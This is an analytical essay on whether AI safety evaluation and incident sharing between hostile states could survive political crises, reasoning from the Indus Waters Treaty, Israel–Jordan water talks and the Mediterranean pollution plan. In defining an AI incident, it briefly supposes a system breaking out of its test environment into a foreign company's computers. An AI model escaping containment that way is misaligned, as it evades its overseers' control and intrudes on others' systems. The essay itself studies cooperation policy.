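# Can technical AI safety cooperation survive between hostile neighbouring states?

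## The question and the argument behind it

Technical cooperation between hostile neighbours is joint or coordinated work by specialists from both states on measurement, testing, standards or warnings. Hostile neighbours are states that share a border, a sea or a river and are at war, have recently fought, or treat each other as military threats. For example, engineers on one side of a border send river readings to engineers on the other, and marine biologists from both shores estimate the size of the same fish stock. Political negotiation is separate and usually handled by other people, and the technical work has sometimes continued for years after the negotiators stopped meeting.

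Technical cooperation between hostile neighbouring states can survive, but it sometimes stops. In April 2025, a day after militants killed tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir, India placed its 1960 river treaty with Pakistan "in abeyance". Soon afterwards it suspended the regular exchange of hydrological data, according to Think Global Health. Norway and Russia, by contrast, agreed fishing quotas for 2026 in December 2025. They agreed quotas for 2027 in October 2026, although Norway had joined European Union sanctions and blacklisted two Russian fishing companies (Bye, 2026, *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027*).

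The contrast matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because several governments now test advanced AI systems for danger, and some have begun to discuss how they would tell each other about an AI accident. No two hostile states have done either for long enough to show how a political crisis would affect the work. The argument that the work could survive one therefore relies on the record of cooperation over seas and rivers, which covers decades and includes wars.

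### What neighbours exchange over seas and rivers

Political scientists call the arrangements behind such exchanges regimes. Stephen Krasner's *Structural causes and regime consequences* (1982) gives the standard definition of regimes as "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge" in one area of policy. In other words, a regime is the agreed way states manage one subject.

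The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which India suspended, contains all four elements. Its principle is that India and Pakistan have a common interest in developing the rivers as well as possible. The norm that follows is that each country should avoid material damage to the other as far as practicable. More exact rules require India to let the three western rivers flow to Pakistan, apart from a list of permitted uses, and leave the three eastern rivers largely to India. The Permanent Indus Commission, with a commissioner from each country, provides the procedure.

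Krasner treated regimes as intervening variables, standing between the basic causes of state behaviour, such as power and interest, and the outcome. The difficult question here is how much influence regimes have of their own. If a regime only reflects what the governments already want, it will stop as soon as they want something else. If it also influences the governments, through habit or because they would lose something by leaving, it may keep the technical work going through a bad period.

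Much of the data the Indus commissioners were supposed to exchange is routine. Article VI lists daily gauge and discharge readings from every observation site, daily releases from reservoirs, and daily withdrawals at the heads of government canals. Each side sends the figures monthly, no later than three months after the month they cover, and either can ask for faster delivery of whatever it needs to operate its own works. Under a separate article, each country agrees to tell the other, as far in advance as practicable, about unusual reservoir discharges and flood flows that may affect it. The treaty therefore has a slow channel for routine measurements and an urgent one for warnings, which is roughly how AI evaluation and AI incident sharing divide.

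Regimes for seas tend to have more members. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has promoted them since 1974, and its *Regional Seas Programme* now covers 18 regions. Most regions have an action plan, a convention that gives the plan a legal basis, and protocols on subjects such as chemical waste or biodiversity. More than 146 countries take part, according to *The "Crown Jewels" of Environmental Diplomacy*, an assessment by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, and the Mediterranean plan set the pattern for the others. Regional units with small specialist centres oversee the practical work, which includes pollution monitoring, information management and marine emergencies, according to the United Nations' *Regional Seas Programme*. Some members are enemies, and an older UNEP paper on reviving the programme listed territorial disputes and a lack of diplomatic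 relations among the constraints on its work.

The Norwegian–Russian fishery is a narrower case, with two states and a handful of fish stocks, and its technical and political work are easy to tell apart. In June 2026 a joint group of Norwegian and Russian scientists recommended a higher cod quota for 2027, as Skeie (2026) reported in *Forskere med kvoteråd for nordøstarktisk torsk i 2027*. The two governments' fisheries commission set the quota in October. It also approved a joint research programme for the coming year, according to Sedova (2026) in *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год*, so the scientists will have new data for their advice.

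### AI safety evaluation and incident sharing

AI safety evaluation is structured testing of an AI system for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour or weak safeguards. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions four common methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which the system is scored. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. A human uplift study compares how well people perform a task, such as planning a laboratory procedure, with and without the system's help. In an agent evaluation, testers give the system tools and a goal and watch what it does over many steps.

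Companies do much of this testing themselves. Governments do it through AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced systems or develop methods for testing them. The institutes' official names vary and have changed. In 2024, for example, the American and British institutes jointly tested o1, a model made by the American company OpenAI, before its release. The two governments are close allies, so the test shows what joint evaluation looks like but provides very little evidence about whether rivals could do it.

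An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm, or acts outside what its operators authorised. A system that broke out of a test environment and entered a foreign company's computers would count even if it damaged nothing. Incident sharing means telling another party about such an event, either at once as a warning or later as a report from which others can learn. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This is an example of a mechanism for incident sharing, but not yet of its use.

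Flood warnings have an advantage over AI warnings because two hydrologists will mostly agree on what a flood is. Bucknall and colleagues propose a common definition of an AI "incident" as a foundation, but states have yet to agree on one. They add that any reporting standard must specify who receives which information and how large an event must be before it has to be reported. They also point out that the existing public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles. These databases may therefore miss the events that a rival would most want to know about.

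### Coordination and collaboration

"Cooperation" covers arrangements that make very different demands on the people involved. Bucknall and colleagues divide it into coordination and collaboration, while noting that scholars have not settled on these terms. In coordination, the parties acknowledge a shared view or agree on a common goal, which each then pursues independently. In collaboration, they work jointly towards a shared goal. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a common intention to steer AI towards beneficial uses, without undertaking anything together. Their example of collaboration is the Anglo-American testing exercise.

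By this distinction, the Norwegian–Russian scientists are collaborating, because they produce a single piece of advice together. The Indus exchange is closer to coordination, because each country's staff read their own gauges and then send the figures across the border. Neither side needs access to the other's control room for this, though the treaty regime also included joint inspection tours, which India also halted.

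The gap between coordination and collaboration is even wider for AI. Two governments could coordinate by adopting the same definition of a dangerous ability, testing their own companies' systems separately and publishing only the method. A quarrel between them might not interrupt this. A joint test of one system, however, may require access to the system itself and to the equipment that runs the test, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a malicious partner could compromise both. Evidence that coordination survives hostility is therefore weak evidence that collaboration would. Coordination can also survive in name only, with two governments still endorsing a shared aim but learning nothing from each other.

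### The argument

The reasoning from seas and rivers to AI has three premises.

Premise 1. Some technical cooperation between adversaries has survived political conflict.

Premise 2. It survived because of identifiable conditions.

Premise 3. AI safety evaluation or incident sharing meets those conditions, or governments can arrange for it to meet them.

Conclusion. AI safety evaluation or incident sharing between adversaries could survive political conflict too.

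Premise 1 is the easiest to establish, because one sound case is enough, and the Indus treaty is one. *India and Pakistan still cannot agree to restore the Indus Waters Treaty* (Chatham House, 2026) recounts how the treaty survived three wars and long diplomatic freezes before 2025. Its breakdown after 65 years does not erase that record. To refute the premise, a critic would have to show, for every case, either that the parties were not really adversaries at the time or that the agreement lasted on paper while they stopped sharing useful information. The second is a real possibility. *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) reports that Naho Mirumachi, a scholar of water politics at King's College London, considers the Indus treaty legally still in place. Anyone who counted treaties in force would therefore score it as a success today, even though Pakistan is not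 receiving the regular data.

Some famous examples of cooperation between enemies do not help establish this premise. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues rightly cite this as a case of rivals cooperating on a strategic technology, but a single transfer cannot show that an exchange lasts. Even cooperation that has survived so far may not survive another year. *The Teetering State of Norwegian-Russian Management Cooperation of Northeast Arctic Cod Stocks* (Brown, 2026) described the future of joint cod management as uncertain a month before the latest quota agreement.

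Premise 2 is a claim about causes, and it is much harder to support. Chatham House attributes the Indus treaty's long life to a shared understanding that the two countries could keep water at least partly insulated from their wider rivalry. Linkage here means making technical cooperation conditional on an unrelated political demand, and insulation means arrangements that make linkage harder or less rewarding. The shared understanding explains little, because it comes close to saying that the two governments kept water separate because they agreed to. India now rejects the idea of insulation, holding that water issues cannot be insulated from cross-border terrorism, according to ISAS (2026), a brief from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore.

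A condition can explain why an exchange survived only if an observer could have checked for it before the crisis. Candidates include mutual dependence, meaning that each side would lose something it values if the exchange stopped, a neutral host, and a timetable that obliges the parties to meet even when they are not on speaking terms. The premise fails if exchanges with these features broke down about as often as exchanges without them. It also fails if the features matter less than who holds power, as Mirumachi's research on several river basins suggests. She finds that conflict and cooperation exist side by side, and that the balance between them shifts with the power relationship between the states and the choices of their elites. The Indus gives her view some support, because the treaty had the same articles and the same commission the day before the suspension as the day after, so its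 written design cannot by itself account for the change.

There is also a sampling problem, because scholars tend to study regimes that lasted for decades, while an exchange that collapsed in its second year may leave hardly any literature. A list of conditions for survival based only on the regimes that lasted could consist of ones that the failures also met.

Premise 3 is an analogy between cooperation on AI safety and cooperation over seas and rivers. To refute it, a critic must name a condition that mattered for seas and rivers, show that AI lacks it, and show that no feasible arrangement would supply it. The last step is hard because almost any arrangement can sound feasible while it remains vague. Anyone who claims that a feasible arrangement would supply the missing condition should therefore describe it, including who would send what to whom and what each government would lose by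 stopping.

The premise may also hold for only one of the two activities. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation between rivals in four areas of technical AI safety. They consider evaluation one of the more challenging areas, partly because techniques for drawing out a system's best performance on a dangerous task can also help a rival improve its own systems. They place incident standards under protocols, one of the two areas they consider less challenging. This ranking gives only limited support to incident sharing, because agreeing on a format for accident reports is much easier than admitting an accident to an adversary.

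Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the conditions in premise 2 are sufficient for survival. If they merely help, AI cooperation that met them would be more likely to survive than cooperation that did not, but its prospects might still be poor. A false premise would not prove that AI cooperation cannot survive, because it might last for reasons that have no parallel in fisheries or rivers. The argument also assumes that cooperation already exists. The Indus exchange was 65 years old when the crisis of 2025 came, and the Norwegian–Russian fisheries commission held its 57th session in 2026. AI cooperation between hostile states would have to begin while they were already hostile.

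### Why the United States and China come into it

The United States and China are rivals but not neighbours. They share no land border or river, and neither depends on the other's river gauges for flood warnings. They are relevant here only because their official attempt at AI cooperation is more developed than that of any other rivals, including hostile neighbours.

Such cooperation is still at an early stage. Bucknall and colleagues found in 2025 that American and Chinese researchers wrote papers together more than researchers from any other two countries. Cooperation between the governments was much more limited, consisting mainly of a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. In September 2026 the two governments added the incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI, which Berkowitz (2026) reported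 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

The United States and China are far apart, so their experience offers only limited evidence about neighbours. Two states with troops facing each other across a disputed line have reason to break off an exchange more often, though they may also have more physical ties that make breaking it off damaging. The American–Chinese channel is at most evidence that rivals can set one up. It has not yet been through a crisis like the one that ended the routine exchange on the Indus.

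## What it means for cooperation to survive: the Indus and the Jordan

"Survival" can mean four things. The agreement may remain legally binding on both states. The officials who run it may keep meeting. Information may keep crossing the border. And that information may be good enough for its recipients to act on.

A treaty, regular meetings and the exchange of data can each continue without the others. A treaty can remain in force while the two governments send each other no data. Two commissioners can hold their annual meeting and sign the minutes without exchanging any figures, or a state can send its figures too late for the other side's engineers to use. Talks can also continue without a treaty, as when Israel and Jordan discussed river flows for decades with no peace treaty or diplomatic relations.

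For AI safety cooperation to survive, usable information has to keep arriving, because a test result or an accident warning is worthless if it never arrives or if nobody can act on it. The law and the meetings matter to the extent that they keep the information coming. Accounts of long-lived treaties tend to dwell on the law and the meetings partly because outsiders can observe these much more easily than the information itself.

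### The Indus exchange before 2025

India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in September 1960, after nine years of negotiations brokered by the World Bank. The treaty gave India the three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej, which carry about 33 million acre-feet of water a year. Pakistan got the three western rivers, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which carry about 135 million, or roughly four-fifths of the total, according to the ISAS brief *The Indus Waters Treaty*.

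The treaty allows India some uses of the western rivers, including limited irrigation and "run-of-river" power plants, which generate electricity from the current and store little water. Much of the information that India must provide under the treaty concerns these plants. India must send Pakistan the details of a new plant at least six months before starting work on the river, and Pakistan then has three months to object.

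The two members of the Permanent Indus Commission are ordinarily senior engineers. They must meet at least once a year, and each side can inspect works on the rivers. *Brief Provisions of Indus Waters Treaty 1960*, a summary by India's Ministry of Water Resources from some time after 2013, records 117 tours and 110 meetings, which is about two meetings a year, twice the minimum.

The treaty survived wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999, but they tested the exchange of information less severely than one might expect of three wars. Full-scale fighting lasted about two and a half weeks in 1965 and about two weeks in 1971. The countries had three months to send river readings, so both could have stopped work for the whole of either war without missing the deadline. The 1971 war was also in December, well after the monsoon floods. The 1999 conflict, in the Kargil district of Kashmir, was a harder test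 because it ran from May to July, into the flood season.

By 1999 India was also sending Pakistan flood data under a separate agreement. After severe floods in 1988, it had agreed to supply regular readings from 1 July to 10 October each year. Asif (2019) reported in *India keeps silence on water accord renewal* that the two countries renewed this Advance Flood Information Agreement every year until 2018, which includes 1999, the year of the Kargil fighting.

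A report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, datelined 3 June and apparently from 2002, is even better evidence. The two armies were then mobilised along the border in a months-long crisis that followed an attack on India's parliament. The commission still met in New Delhi and settled the terms for the coming season's flood data. Pakistan would pay $1.8 million in transmission charges, and India would leave out data from two sites, Thein Dam on the Ravi and Reasi on the Chenab.

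Sources disagree about how long this lasted. Qazi (2025), a Pakistani lawyer who argues that India is now breaking the treaty, accepts in *Implementing the Indus Water Treaty’s Data-Exchange Regime* that both countries generally met their data obligations until May 2022. This is probably too generous. In 2019, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir and Indian air strikes on Pakistan, India declined to renew the flood agreement. India's commissioner, P. K. Saxena, said that this did not affect the treaty and that India would still report "extraordinary discharges and flood flows", according to Scroll's *India opts out of agreement to share hydrological data with Pakistan*. But a Pakistani official complained in Dawn's *India finally shares floodwater discharge data* (2019) that India had also sent no flow data under the treaty since May and had shown no interest in the annual meeting due that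 month.

India resumed sending data in August 2019, when water from Indian dams was already coming down the Sutlej. Pakistan's commissioner told a Senate committee that India had given timely warning, but the irrigation minister of Pakistan's Punjab province objected that India was reporting from only one site, once a day. Both could be right, since the commissioner was judging the emergency warning and the minister was judging the regular readings.

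By July 2024 the same commissioner, Shah (2024), was telling a court of arbitration that India had cut back commission meetings and inspection tours and that there were problems with its hydrological and flood data. Shah was presenting Pakistan's case, but the record of meetings supports part of the complaint. *Beyond abeyance* (Ali, 2026) reports that the commission has held no formal annual meeting since 2022, so the commissioners had already gone almost three years without one when India suspended the treaty in 2025.

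### Abeyance and the rulings against it

An attack at Pahalgam killed 26 people on 22 April 2025. Pakistan denies involvement. The next day, India's Cabinet Committee on Security decided to hold the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance "until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism", according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026). This is a clear case of linkage, because nothing Pakistan did about water could satisfy the condition. As Mirumachi points out in King's Global Affairs, the word "abeyance" does not occur in the treaty, which provides only for modification or termination.

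The suspension affected data far more than water. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) explains that India could still use little more of the western rivers than before, because it lacks the reservoirs to hold them back. But India can change the timing of the flow. It briefly restricted the water at two dams, according to Chatham House, and in early May 2025 it released water that raised the Chenab and did not notify Pakistan through the commission, according to Qazi. Even small operations like these are harder to cope with downstream when they come without warning.

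A court of arbitration in The Hague was already considering Pakistan's objections to the design of two Indian power plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. The treaty provides for such courts. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the court's secretariat, the judges decided unanimously in June 2025 that India's announcement did not end their authority to hear the case. India ignored an invitation to the next hearing, in April 2026. On 31 August the judges ruled, again unanimously, that the treaty "remains fully in force".

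Their reasoning, which ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) sets out at length, makes the treaty about as well insulated in law as a treaty can be. They held that only the two countries together can modify or end it. They took India's allegation of terrorism seriously but found that, even if it were true, terrorism would not be a material breach, because the treaty concerns only the use of the rivers. They found no armed conflict between the two countries at the time of the ruling, and added that a treaty of this type would remain in operation during one.

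India rejects the ruling. Its foreign ministry says that the World Bank set up the court in breach of the treaty and that the court has no jurisdiction over India's sovereign decisions (Mohan, 2026, *India Rejects Ruling On Indus Waters Treaty*). The complaint about the court has some substance. In 2022 the World Bank appointed both a neutral expert and the chairman of the court to deal with the dispute over the plants, and admitted that running two processes at once posed "practical and legal challenges". But a defect in the court would not make the suspension lawful, because India would still need a rule that allows one party to suspend the treaty by itself.

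The ruling has not led India to resume sharing data. The judges declined Pakistan's request for an interim order that India return to full compliance while they considered the treaty's status, according to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026). But they restricted construction at Ratle and ordered India to report any change to the building schedule, partly because it had stopped volunteering updates. India says the court's pronouncements will not affect its projects.

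In October 2026 India's terms were the same as in April 2025. Its home minister, Amit Shah, has said that the treaty "will never be restored". At the end of 2026 Pakistan and the court still considered the treaty law, but the commission was not holding its annual meetings and the monthly sharing of river data had not resumed. India had continued to send some flood warnings.

### The flood notice of 24 August 2025

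In late August 2025, Jammu, a city in Indian-administered Kashmir, recorded 190.4 millimetres of rain in 24 hours, its second-highest daily total since 1926, according to The Wire. The river Tawi flows through Jammu and joins the Chenab, which carries its water through Pakistan's Punjab province.

On 24 August the Indian High Commission in Islamabad sent Pakistan's foreign ministry a flood warning, which Arab News' *India warns Pakistan of flood despite suspension of Indus water-sharing treaty* (2025) quotes. The letter gave the river and site (Tawi, Jammu), the date and time (24 August, 10:00) and, as flood data, only the words "high flood".

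This was the first publicly known official contact between the two governments in months, according to AP's *India warns Pakistan of flood threat in first known official contact* (2025). An Indian official told The Wire that India had used the High Commission rather than its Indus commissioner because the treaty was in abeyance. Another described the warning as humanitarian. Pakistan's foreign ministry confirmed receiving the warning but objected to the channel India had used, according to Dawn's *FO confirms India’s flood warnings, notes use of diplomatic channel over IWC* (2025).

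The treaty's flood clause calls for each country to share only "any information it may have" and prescribes no format, so two words could satisfy it if India had nothing more. But India presumably had a river measurement too, because someone in Jammu would have needed one to classify the flood as high.

Under the 1989 agreement, India would have sent the measurement. The Tawi at Jammu was one of the nine sites that the agreement covered, and India's reports gave the discharge, the volume of water passing the site each second. Engineers in both countries express it in cusecs, or cubic feet per second. The reports also became more frequent as a river rose. Asif gives the thresholds for two sites on the Sutlej:

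| Time between reports | Flow at Rupar (cusecs) | Flow at Harike (cusecs) |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 50,000 to 150,000 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Three hours | 150,000 to 250,000 | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| One hour | Above 250,000 | Above 150,000 |

Pakistan's Flood Forecasting Division used such figures during the Sutlej flood of August 2019. It knew that India had released 158,000 cusecs from two dams about 24 hours earlier. At four in the afternoon the gauge at Ganda Singhwala, where the Sutlej enters Pakistan, showed 48,000 cusecs and rising. The forecasters expected 100,000 by the evening and a peak of about 140,000 the next morning. They forecast that the peak would reach the barrage at Sulemanki on 23 August, with up to 130,000 cusecs late that night, and the next barrage, Islam, from the night of 26 August, with 70,000 to 100,000. This gave people living near Islam about a week's notice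 of the flood and its likely size.

"High flood" is of little use for a calculation like this because the category covers a range of flows, and a single report does not show whether the river is still rising. A second reading three hours later would help settle that, but the letter contained no promise of one.

The warning still had some value. Punjab's disaster management authority issued an alert for the districts of Gujrat and Sialkot and asked local administrations to activate flood monitoring and early warning systems. Two words were enough for the authority to go on alert, but not to estimate which villages the water would reach or decide when to open a barrage's gates. Whether information is usable therefore depends on what the recipient has to decide.

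Sending warnings through diplomats also affected what the two sides could communicate. When India later warned of a flood on the Sutlej, the information went from its Indus commission staff to the High Commission, then to Pakistan's foreign ministry, and only then to the meteorologists and the disaster authority, according to The News. Engineers still supplied the information, but it now reached the engineers who needed it through diplomats, who can forward a message within minutes but cannot explain a strange reading. Qazi argues that the commission gave the two sides a common record and a place to ask immediate questions, and that occasional diplomatic alerts provide neither.

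The comparison with the 1989 agreement is a little unfair to India, which regarded that agreement as a gesture of goodwill and had left it six years earlier. The 2025 notice was a smaller reduction from what Pakistan received in August 2019, which was a daily figure for one site. But with warnings alone, Pakistan cannot tell whether a day with no message means that there is no flood or that India has not reported one. In July 2026 Pakistan accused India of failing to warn it of floods. India replied that the rivers had not reached the extraordinary levels that require a warning, and promised to share high-flood data through diplomatic channels "as and when a situation arises", according to The Week (2026). Pakistan could have checked India's claim about the river levels if it had still received daily readings from the Indian gauges, even late ones.

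### Did the treaty last because it required so little?

One objection to treating the Indus as a success is that each country had its own rivers and did not need the other's help to run its canals, so there was little joint work that could break down. Ali reports that some experts think this rigid division of the rivers encouraged a narrow, zero-sum approach instead of cooperation across the whole basin.

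The history of the disputes mostly supports this. Most have concerned the western rivers, where the division is incomplete because India may build power plants but Pakistan may challenge the designs. A neutral expert decided the dispute over the Baglihar plant in 2007. A court of arbitration gave its final award on Kishenganga in 2013, and the current proceedings concern Kishenganga again, together with Ratle. The two governments agreed on the design of the Salal plant in 1978 without a third party, but since then disputes over large, contested plants have usually gone to one.

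But the objection goes too far if it implies that there was no cooperation to preserve. For almost thirty years, India had people read river gauges and send the figures to Pakistan through every flood season, at times hourly. Pakistan received most of the benefit because it lies downstream. The division of the rivers did not require this exchange, and that division had not changed when the data stopped in 2025.

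The light workload probably made the treaty easy to maintain. The Indus is therefore evidence about coordination more than about collaboration, whereas jointly testing an AI system would be closer to collaboration, like designing a dam together.

### Talking without a treaty on the Jordan

Israel and Jordan, by contrast, had no agreed division of the Yarmouk, the largest tributary of the Jordan River, though both drew water from it close to where the two rivers meet. Between 1953 and 1955 an American envoy, Eric Johnston, negotiated a plan for sharing the basin. Technical experts on both sides accepted its main terms, but the Arab League did not approve it. Jordan did not recognise Israel, and the two states remained formally at war until 1994.

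Their water officials met in secret anyway. The geographer Aaron Wolf and colleagues, in *Managing Water Conflict and Cooperation* (2005), trace the meetings to the failure of Johnston's plan. The officials met near the confluence of the two rivers, under United Nations auspices, in what became known as the Picnic Table Talks. They discussed how much water was in the river, how much each side was taking and what to do about the sediment that built up near the intake of Jordan's main canal. When the Yarmouk ran low in summer, a bank of sediment in the wrong place could change how much water each country received, so the information was immediately useful, at least for this short stretch of river.

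In the Jordan case, no treaty existed at the time, so cooperation could not survive in the first sense, but information was still exchanged. The Indus after 2025 is the opposite case. A court has declared the treaty fully in force, but the two countries do not exchange routine data. Together, the cases show that a binding agreement is neither necessary for an exchange of technical information nor sufficient to keep one going.

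The Jordan case is imperfect evidence that cooperation can survive hostility. The talks did not protect the waterworks from the conflict. In 1969 Israel responded to Palestinian guerrilla attacks from Jordanian territory with raids that disabled Jordan's main irrigation canal, and the repairs required American mediation. The hostility was also milder in private than in public, since King Hussein of Jordan met Israeli leaders secretly for many years. A critic could say that the two governments were not full adversaries, although they fought each other in the 1967 war. Because the meetings were secret, much of the evidence comes from participants, such as the Jordanian water official Munther Haddadin, whose *Diplomacy on the Jordan* appeared in 2001, and it is difficult to judge how complete or accurate the figures were.

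Secrecy may have helped the talks to last. A government that has never admitted to holding talks has less to gain from announcing that it has ended them. India, by contrast, suspended its Indus treaty publicly in response to a public outrage.

Technical contact between Israel and Jordan over the Jordan River began about four decades before the 1994 peace treaty gave their exchange a legal basis. The treaty provided for a Joint Water Committee, through which the two countries agreed to share data. According to Chatham House, the treaty's water arrangements have largely endured despite political tension.

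### A scale from intact to stopped

A verdict of "survived" or "failed" would hide most of these differences. The following scale records only what reaches the other country, not legal status or meetings.

| Stage | What reaches the other country | Example from the Indus |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The agreed information, on time, through the agreed channel and in usable form | The flood-season readings that India undertook to send under the 1989 agreement |
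| Degraded | Less than the agreed information, such as fewer sites or less frequent readings, through the same channel | Readings from one site on the Sutlej, once a day, in August 2019 |
| Rerouted | Some information, through a channel that exists for another purpose | Flood warnings through the High Commission since August 2025 |
| Stopped | Nothing | The monthly river data since India suspended the treaty in 2025 |

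Each kind of information needs its own place on the scale, because a single regime can be at several stages at once. On the Indus, flood warnings are rerouted while routine data have stopped. The stages can also overlap, as in the notice of 24 August, which was both degraded and rerouted. But a full set of hourly readings sent through an embassy would be more useful to a forecaster than one daily figure sent through the proper commission. The Picnic Table Talks do not fit the "intact" row, because there was no agreed set of data to compare them with. The only fair test is whether the officials learned enough to manage the river.

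## Scientist networks and the Mediterranean pollution plan

The Mediterranean involved many more governments and disputes than the Jordan, where a few water officials from two countries met beside one stretch of river. On 4 February 1975, sixteen coastal states adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan, a UNEP programme for measuring and reducing pollution in the sea. Egypt and Israel both took part, sixteen months after the war of October 1973. So did Greece and Turkey, which had nearly gone to war over Cyprus the previous summer.

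A year later the coastal states agreed a treaty, the Barcelona Convention, to give the plan a legal basis. It came into force in 1978 and now has 22 parties (21 Mediterranean countries and the European Union) and seven protocols, on subjects from dumping by ships to coastal planning. Under the plan's monitoring programme, MED POL, national laboratories measure pollutants in sediment, water and marine animals and report the results to a secretariat in Athens.

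Political scientists know the plan mainly through Peter Haas, an American scholar of international relations. In *Do regimes matter?* (1989) and his book *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990), Haas argued that a network of scientists had changed what the Mediterranean governments wanted. The evidence that scientists built the regime is much better than the evidence that they kept it going through conflict, though readers have often drawn both conclusions from his work.

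### What an epistemic community is

Haas called the network an epistemic community. In a 1992 introduction to the idea, he defined this as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", with an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. The members may come from several disciplines and countries, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is true, and a policy they want governments to adopt. In the Mediterranean they were mostly marine scientists and ecologists, including some UNEP officials. They believed that waste from land, as well as from ships, was damaging the sea, and they wanted governments to control both.

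A lobby also wants a policy, but to serve its members' interests. Haas suggested that an epistemic community and a lobby would respond differently to new evidence. If research showed that a pollutant was harmless, an epistemic community would stop asking for controls on it, while a trade association of filter manufacturers would probably keep asking.

A marine chemist can belong to an epistemic community and also sit on an official delegation, but delegations act on instructions, so at the negotiating table the chemist has to defend the government's position. Unofficial diplomacy, which diplomats often call "track two", brings together academics, retired officials and others who have no authority to negotiate, usually to look for a political compromise. The participants need not agree about what caused the conflict, and are unlikely to.

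A profession is much broader than an epistemic community because its members have the same training but not the same policy aims. Haas gave the example of Keynesian economists, who might be an epistemic community within the wider economics profession.

The definition can be circular. If an observer identifies the community by which experts governments listened to, then governments listened to it by definition. To avoid this, a researcher has to establish who shared the beliefs, and what posts they held, separately from what their governments later did.

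### How the scientists gained influence

Haas's explanation starts with Mediterranean governments' uncertainty about pollution in the early 1970s. They could see oil on their beaches, but they did not know what else was in the water, how far the pollution travelled or which country it came from. They therefore consulted marine scientists, who had methods for finding out.

UNEP then gave the scientists money, equipment and training. MED POL began in 1975 with seven pilot projects, for which each state nominated research centres. *Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Frantzi, 2007) reports that there were then too few trained scientists and laboratories around the Mediterranean for a full monitoring programme. UNEP directed its resources mainly to institutes in the less developed countries, which needed them most. A laboratory in Algiers or Alexandria could then produce its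 own results instead of relying on French or Italian ones, and its government had less reason to suspect that foreigners had written the conclusions.

Many governments were setting up environment ministries or agencies after the United Nations' first big conference on the environment, in Stockholm in 1972. These bodies needed staff who understood pollution, and members of the network took some of the posts or became regular advisers.

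Finally, national policies converged. Officials in several capitals now had similar beliefs about what was wrong with the sea, so they recommended similar laws at home and supported stronger international rules. The first two protocols, in 1976, covered dumping and emergencies such as oil spills. In 1980 the parties added a protocol on pollution from land, which was much more demanding because it affected sewage works, factories and farms.

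According to Haas, the Mediterranean regime changed who advised the governments, and the new advisers then changed what the governments wanted. This is one way a regime could have influence of its own.

### Haas's evidence

Haas interviewed over ninety people and compared countries around the Mediterranean. If he was right, policy should have changed most where members of the network had gained posts or regular access to ministers, and least where they had not.

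Algeria and Egypt are Haas's most striking cases, because both reversed their positions. Algeria's president, Houari Boumediène, had said he was against improving the environment if it meant less bread for Algerians. Algeria did not sign the Barcelona Convention in 1976, but it joined in 1981 and passed a general law on environmental protection two years later. Egypt's government had also been wary of pollution controls that might slow industrial growth, but later came to support them. Haas attributed both changes to scientists who had gained influence within the state.

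Algeria's reversal is better evidence than a simple difference between two countries, because its coastline and need for industry were much the same before and after. But other things changed besides its scientific advice. Boumediène died in 1978, and his successor might have taken a different view of the environment even without advice from marine biologists. In the same years, Egypt made peace with Israel and moved closer to the West, which gave it other reasons to cooperate with a UN programme.

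Italy supports Haas's argument in a different way. It had excellent marine scientists, but they had little access to policymaking, and Italy acted more slowly than its expertise would suggest. It had no environment ministry until 1986. This counts against the simpler theory that countries with good science adopt good policies. However, Haas could also explain away any disappointing country after the fact by blaming weak access.

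Haas pointed to signs that coastal waters had at least stopped deteriorating while the population and industry along the coast grew. The public MED POL records for 1975 to 1993 are too thin to confirm this or to show whether the Mediterranean as a whole became cleaner or dirtier. Frantzi and Lovett (2008), in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, looked for trends in these records. Those on metals and other trace elements contained about 10,000 samples from 812 monitoring stations, but 727 of the stations had fewer than 25 observations each for the whole period, counting every substance and species together. Even the station with the most mercury readings, near Haifa in Israel, had only 98 readings of the chosen fish over six years, and they showed no obvious trend.

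The period's most influential pollution figure was unreliable. An early MED POL study estimated that up to 80% of the sea's pollution came from activities on land. Frantzi explains that the researchers had used a rapid estimation method instead of measurements, and that the first report was later withdrawn because of errors. By then it had alarmed UNEP and the governments. Later MED POL reports supported the conclusion that most of the pollution came from land, so the mistake did not misdirect policy, but it shows that governments were responding to the scientists' authority more than to their data.

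### How the plan contained the Arab–Israeli conflict

Scientific agreement alone would not have brought Arab and Israeli representatives into the same programme. Haas describes several practical arrangements that made this easier.

Israel kept a low profile at the Barcelona meeting of February 1975, which allowed Arab governments to take part without appearing to deal with it. UNEP did not invite the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), whose presence would probably have shifted the discussion from sewage to recognition. Recognition was a live issue because the UN General Assembly had given the PLO observer status less than three months earlier.

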